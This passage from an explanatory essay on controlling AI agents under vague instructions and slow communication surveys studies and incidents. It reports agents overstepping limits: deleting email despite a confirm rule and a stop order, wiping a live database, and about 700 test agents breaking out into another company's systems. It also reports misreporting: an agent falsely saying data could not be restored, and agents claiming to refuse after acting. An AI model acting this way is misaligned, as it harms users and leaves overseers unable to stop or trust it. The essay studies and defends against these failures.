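Duan and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion about GPT-4o, which was in both studies. They put its "very likely" at 36%, compared with 85% for people, and its "likely" at zero. They had the model answer science questions using such phrases, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. They never asked it what the phrases meant. Nobody uses "likely" to mean zero, so that figure must reflect the model's wrong answers or the fitting method. The values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that Duan and colleagues rescaled them, and the distances between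 them may mean little.

The two findings can both be true, because a model may correctly report that people take "very likely" to mean about 85% and still use the phrase for answers that are usually wrong. Petridis and colleagues' test is the better guide to how an agent will read a trigger. Duan and colleagues' test is the better guide to how far an overseer can trust the words in an agent's reports, and its results suggest that the overseer should be wary when a model says success is still very likely.

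A model's own opinion can also change how it reads someone else's words. Belem and colleagues repeated their test with general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. A model should give the same number for "likely" in both cases, because the question is what the speaker believes. The six best models answered 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and for "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. People's answers shifted much less. With 400 more statements taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models again showed a difference, of 6 to 17 points.

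A distant agent with this bias would discount the warnings it most needs. If scouts report that an attack is possible but the agent thinks the enemy is weak, it may take the report to mean there is almost no danger. Neither of the 2026 papers repeats this test, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same bias.

### From a number to a decision

Most of this evidence concerns words for probability, and readings of "heavy" may vary more or less than readings of "likely". The participants also faced no consequences for their answers. An agent biased toward stopping late might define "heavy" as 10% and still justify continuing at 15%. One of the trading models in Nof1's trials identified an error in its profit target but held its position anyway, so an agent may not follow even a number it set for itself.

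A more direct test would give people and models the same order, show them losses rising day by day, and record when they withdrew. The officers' readings of 10% and 30% are invented, and only such a test could show whether real agents differ that much.

### Adding numbers and examples

Experiments suggest that writing the number next to the word helps if readers cannot miss the number. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested 924 people on the terms that American intelligence agencies use, each of which has an official range. When the range stood in brackets after the word, 66% of people's readings agreed with it, compared with 32% when they saw no range. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note helped little. In a 24-country study, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit from adding ranges to statements about climate change.

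Even when people could see the range, their readings disagreed with it about a third of the time. The experiments also measured people's understanding rather than their actions. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people often treat a round number as an approximation, so an agent might read "30%" as permission to wait until 33%. "Withdraw at 30% or more, without exception" would be safer, provided the overseer also says 30% of what. A unit that has lost 30% of its riflemen may have lost only 15% of its total strength.

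Worked examples could convey what a number leaves out, such as how much more loss the overseer would accept to save the bridge. Neither Wintle's group nor Budescu's tested worked examples, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on how courts use precedents.

Another approach is to let the agent keep its own vocabulary and learn how it uses words. Duan and colleagues intended their fitted numbers for this. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human averages ranked a right answer from GPT-4o above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The fitted numbers raised this to about 60%, which is still not much better than chance. The method also needs hundreds of earlier answers whose correctness the overseer can check. She might have such records for a model she uses every day, but she is unlikely to have them for an officer on his first mission.

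### Plain language as a language of command

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone (2026) argues that ordinary language is a poor way to command machines. People developed it for talking to both friends and rivals, so it allows ambiguity, and speakers leave out whatever they expect listeners to work out from context. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to state everything the machine needs. Military communication falls in between, with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats a message to confirm it.

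Freestone recommends language models for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but advises against using them for tasks that require high trust or autonomous decisions. That advice would hold even if the models understood orders as reliably as soldiers do. The experiments partly support this caution, since small models were erratic and a model's beliefs could distort its reading. But the larger models read probability words about as well as people, and armies have always given people high-stakes orders in words. Any reason to treat the larger models differently from people would therefore have to be something else, perhaps the training and experience that officers share, which Freestone credits with making military language work.

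A programming language would also solve only part of the overseer's problem. It can express "withdraw at 30%" without ambiguity, but she would have to foresee every case she wants it to cover, and she uses words like "heavy" partly because she can't do that. A sensible compromise is to put the limits she is sure of into software and use words for the rest.

Readback could make vague thresholds safer if the agent answered with a number. Repeating "withdraw if losses become heavy" confirms only that the agent heard the order. If he says "I will withdraw at 10%", the overseer can correct him before he leaves, while a correction takes only seconds. With a language model, she should ask several times in separate conversations, because some small models give a different answer each time.

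## Software agents with unclear instructions and limits

A software agent can exceed its limits even when its instructions are clear. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort through her overfull inbox. OpenClaw lets a language model run commands on its owner's computer, and the owner can message it by phone. Yue told it to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her email without asking.

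Yue noticed the deletions while they were still happening, because the agent sent its commands to her phone as it ran them. Her post does not give the number of minutes that had passed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a screenshot in which one command would trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on. She also ordered it to stop, but it carried on (Krebs on Security, 2026). In her post, she compared running to her Mac mini, the computer that hosted the agent, to defusing a bomb (Fortune, 2026). She later told the agent that it had not stopped until she killed every process on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

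The agent's reports and Yue's orders arrived almost instantly. Nearly all of the delay came in stopping the agent, as it did for the *Mangola* at Batavia, and it would have been much longer if Yue had been away from home.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space. If the summary left out her instruction, the model no longer had it when it chose its next command. This explanation is plausible, but she inferred it. The agent's later apology for breaking her rule neither supports nor weakens it, because language models readily apologise when users complain. If she is right, a stop instruction that exists only in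 the conversation is most likely to disappear during a long task, when the overseer is also most likely to be elsewhere.

### Damage in nine seconds

Two months later, an agent did its damage too quickly for anyone to intervene. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. It was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Using an access token with very broad permissions, it deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single command and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

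The limit in this case was an assumption that work on the test copy would stay there. Nothing in the instruction or the software enforced it. Jer Crane, the founder, could not have stopped the agent however closely he watched, so only a limit already in place could have helped.

Replit, another maker of coding agents, had a similar failure in July 2025. Its agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. An overseer who had only the agent's account might not have tried to recover it. Replit's chief executive responded by separating test databases from live ones automatically and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both changes enforce limits through software,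 so they do not depend on the agent keeping track of an instruction.

### Agents that guess

These incidents became news because they went badly, so they cannot show how often agents overstep. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured this with a test called UnderspecBench. It has 69 families of maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family, then varied it in three ways:

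- **Intent** has four levels, from a complete statement of the action to one without most of its context.
- **Target** has four levels, from the exact name of the object to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **Possible damage** has two levels. The job is either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

This gives 32 versions of each task, differing only in wording, and 2,208 prompts in all. Each agent worked in a sealed environment with nobody to approve its commands. Ordinary code then compared the state of the system before and after the run with the one correct result. A run counted as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required.

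| Agent program and model | Runs in which it acted | Oversteps, share of all runs | Oversteps, share of runs in which it acted | Runs in which it asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
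| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but those figures include only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The worst agent also depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in the most runs overall because it acted so often, while Codex-5.1-mini in its own maker's program did so in the largest share of the runs in which it acted. An overseer estimating the damage to expect from a batch of vague instructions needs the share of all runs.

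Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions far more often than DeepSeek-v4. Asking prevented some overstepping, but when Haiku did act, it overstepped about as often as DeepSeek-v4 did.

Agents made the most mistakes when the target was vague. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of their actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues found from the logs that agents looked around, picked a plausible object and acted on it. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. This is probably because an agent that knows the exact object can often work out what its user wants done with it.

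### Why warnings of damage had so little effect

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and 64.0% when it was large. A sensible agent would have changed its behaviour more. By the test used earlier for bomber crews, if a wrong action does four times as much harm as a needless halt, an agent should stop once there is a 20% chance that its overseer wants it to. If a wrong action does forty times as much harm, the agent should stop at about 2.4%.

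Ji and colleagues think the agents respond to missing facts rather than to danger. If an instruction mentions "the old branch" and there are three old branches, the agent has an obvious question to ask. A statement that the system is live raises no such question, so the agent goes ahead. Consistent with this, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often as the possible damage grew.

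The test's design may also explain part of the result. When the instruction is explicit, an agent should act on a live system as readily as on a contained one, so only the vague versions could show added caution. The files and tools were the same in both cases, so an agent that inspected them might have found no sign of the danger that the wording described. Neither point explains why the agents' actions were hardly more accurate on live systems (43.0% correct) than on contained ones (42.4%).

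The five combinations use small or inexpensive models, and more capable ones may do better. UnderspecBench also doesn't test vagueness about time. None of its prompts includes an instruction to stop "if this takes too long" or "when errors become frequent", so it is a better test of whether agents stay within a task's limits than of whether they would obey a fallback trigger.

### Seventeen models and a cancelled flight

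Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, came closer to testing triggers. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should do the task in one version, but in the other the detail makes the task wrong or unsafe, and the agent should refuse or ask. For example, one task is to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law, but in the second version the official register gives the approved year as 2025.

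An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. One that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. Guessing at random scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

| Developer | Models and share of pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 39.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, Sonnet 4.6 53.4%, Haiku 4.5 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 52.5%, GPT-5 49.6%, GPT-5.4 48.7%, GPT-OSS-120B 46.2%, GPT-5.2 42.9%, GPT-5.1 40.6%, GPT-4o 33.0% |
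| Z.ai | GLM-5 47.8% |
| MiniMax | M2.5 41.9% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 41.4%, V4 Pro 36.9% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 33.4% |

The two leading models had nearly equal overall scores but different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases where it should act, but held back in only 65.4% of the cases where it should not. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. An overseer more concerned about overruns than false stops would prefer Opus.

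The tests predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which came out in the summer of 2026. Newer models do not necessarily do better. Anthropic's and Google's models got better at holding back from one generation to the next, but OpenAI's GPT-5 series and DeepSeek's models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work, for instance in a tool's reply. These tasks are the closest equivalent to a trigger in the field. In 74% of the failures to stop on these tasks, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's reply. Better sensors or reports would not have prevented those failures, because the agent already had the information it needed.

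Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something they could not undo. In one task, the agent had to cancel a flight and book another, but the requirements for the new booking were contradictory. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller without a flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was unavailable and still sent $500. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the forbidden step and then claimed to have refused. Such a claim would mislead an overseer who reads only the final message.

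A more common failure, in 17.8% of those runs, was to stop without saying so. This does no direct harm, but the overseer may assume the work is still going on. Kimi K2.5 stopped this way in more than a third of its cases.

The agents were also no more likely to hold back when the task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it asked only for a report. Damage warnings likewise had a weak effect in UnderspecBench, a separate test with much weaker models. Language models wrote the tasks, GPT-5.4 judged the replies, and each model tried each task only once, so small differences in the scores mean little, though three human reviewers found at least 94% of a sample of the pairs to be sound.

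### Limits kept outside the model

Since agents may lose an instruction or continue despite a reason to stop, several groups have put limits into simpler software around the model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that sits between a language model and a drone. The server checks every command, keeps its own record of the mission, and enforces a boundary that the model cannot change. No drone crossed the boundary in 110 simulated trials that tested it.

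A 37.8-minute drone mission run by an ordinary script survived a four-minute loss of connection because the server had a record of the drone's remaining tasks. On another flight, the researchers shut down the controlling program mid-survey and the drone kept flying. But when a language model supervised the long mission, six of the nine scored trials failed.

Most of the eleven models flew the short missions well. They had trouble with missions of several steps, where the starting point, remaining legs and finishing condition were recorded only in the model's conversation. The server's tools made this worse by reporting on the whole mission when they had information only about the current leg, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore attribute some of the failures to their own software. They conclude that the component that holds the mission record should also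 report the mission's status.

A deadline is part of that record. By the same reasoning, the server should keep the time, because it can count minutes without relying on the model. This extends their principle, which they drew from failures over routes and completion, but it takes very little work to follow.

Permissions that expire are another limit of this kind. In *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), several agents control the lights, speakers and television in a home. A central agent issues every permission, which states who may use it, on what device, within what range of settings and until when. The software at the device refuses any command without a valid permission. An agent that loses contact with the central agent therefore can no longer act once its permission expires, much as a bomber crew without an order had to turn back.

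Zhan and colleagues restarted a crashed agent and had it repeat a command from before the crash. The system rejected all five expired or invalid permissions in the test and no valid ones. The test covered one home with about ten devices, and the design assumes that agents may crash but will not cheat.

Permissions that expire protect against lost messages but not against slow ones. Suppose messages take two days each way, and an overseer sends a fresh permission every day that lasts one day after it arrives. If trouble starts on day 0, she hears of it on day 2 and stops sending permissions. The last one reaches the agent by day 4 and expires by day 5. An order to halt sent on day 2 would arrive on day 4, but the permission expires even if no order gets through.

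An expiry time would not have protected PocketOS's live database, because the deletion took nine seconds and almost any permission lasts longer than that. The other terms of a HearthNet permission might have protected it, since a token limited to the test copy could not have deleted the live database.

### Heartbeats and time limits

A heartbeat is a short message that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. HearthNet's central agent marks another agent as unresponsive when it misses two heartbeats in a row, with a default of 60 seconds. It then reassigns the unfinished work only to an agent that can do it and can get a new permission.

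Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for such messages in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*. Monitoring software routinely discards some of the data it receives, so a missing record may mean that nothing happened, the software dropped the record or the agent has stopped running. Under the protocol, each agent declares in advance how often it will report, and every server applies the same rules for deciding that an agent is unreachable. A server can also mark an agent as stalled if its heartbeats continue but its work makes no progress. A report of misbehavior from a supervisor or safety program can override the agent's own report. The proposal is a first draft, published for comment in October 2026, and no standards body has adopted it.

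A heartbeat lets the overseer check whether the agent is still running, while a space probe's command-loss timer lets the probe detect that it has stopped hearing from its overseer. A system with only a heartbeat would discover that Yue's agent had crashed, but would not stop the agent if Yue lost her phone. The proposed "quarantined" status only labels the agent, which may still be running, so another program has to cut it off.

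The simplest limit is a timer in ordinary software that ends the task after a set period, like the one that shuts down the lunar rovers twice an hour. It works without any messages, but it may end a job at a bad moment, such as after the agent has cancelled one flight and before it has booked the next. The overseer should therefore check beforehand that the work can safely stop at any point, or have the agent book the new flight before cancelling the old one.

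### The cost of asking

One objection to this caution is that an agent that keeps stopping to ask leaves the work to its overseer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, a figure Ji and colleagues cite. Anthropic treats the fatigue from repeated requests as a reason to offer a mode with fewer of them.

If users approve 93% of requests and refuse the other 7% for good reasons, asking is worthwhile whenever a wrong action does more than about 13 times as much harm as a needless pause (93 divided by 7). When the user is at a keyboard, a pause lasts a few seconds, so asking is worthwhile if each refusal saves a few minutes of repair. If an answer takes a day, a wrong action has to do more harm than about 13 days of waiting. An agent that should ask constantly in an office should therefore ask much less often when its overseer is far away.

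The 93% approval rate may also mean that some people have stopped reading the requests and approve harmful actions along with the rest. The rate cannot show how often this happens, because the data do not distinguish careless approvals from careful ones. Yue's case does not help answer this, because her agent did not ask for approval.

A better check can reduce pauses without letting more mistakes through. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a program that examines each action before the agent takes it. The program checks whether the chosen tool suits the request, whether the details come from the user or the tools, and whether the request has only one reasonable reading. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent is about to send him $30, the program blocks the payment.

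On office tasks that the agent would have completed successfully, this program intervened in 13.0% of cases, compared with 31.2% for a language model that simply judged whether each action was acceptable. On actions that did depart from the user's wishes, the program's error rate was 18.7%, compared with 32.4% for the simple judge. On a separate set of safety tests, the error rates were 2.1% and 44.3%. In a run of 20 successful tasks, the program would cause about three interruptions instead of six, saving about three days if each interruption meant a day's wait for the overseer.

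Asking early helps too. In 166 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, an agent could see the problem from the instruction or its list of tools before it started work. The proportion may be quite different in real work, since Liu and colleagues chose how many tasks of each kind to include. An agent that checked its instructions for gaps while its overseer was still within reach could get answers about them in seconds.

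### Legal duties to provide a stop

So far, whoever builds or uses the agent has chosen its limits, but some laws now require a way to stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that the Act rarely specifies what a safe state is or who has to press the button. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

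He also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI systems. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident under rules he had fixed beforehand. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop. When a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while cases involving harms such as misinformation or financial loss mostly lacked somebody with the legal authority to stop it.

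The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often attempts to stop an AI system succeed. Two models can agree because they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two trained lawyers would be. News reports may also omit that somebody switched the system off, and a system that someone stopped before it did any harm would usually not appear in a collection of harmful incidents. The contrast between kinds of harm is more useful, because these problems would distort it only if they affected some kinds much more than others.

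A stop button does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button, although they could all see what was happening and did not need permission. The man died ten days later.

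Overseers of software agents often cannot see what the agents are doing. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A stop button at OpenAI would not have helped during those four days because nobody there knew of a reason to press it.

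*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an overseer has less control as agents work across more organisations. A company can halt every agent in its own claims department. On a platform shared with other firms, it can halt only its own agents and must rely on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no one with authority over the other agents. Perez similarly warns that stopping an agent in one place may leave its work running elsewhere, and he recommends a duty to maintain a way of halting it at every point where someone could do so.

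A stop can also affect more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was a false stop for its American users. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after it had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a system may restart.
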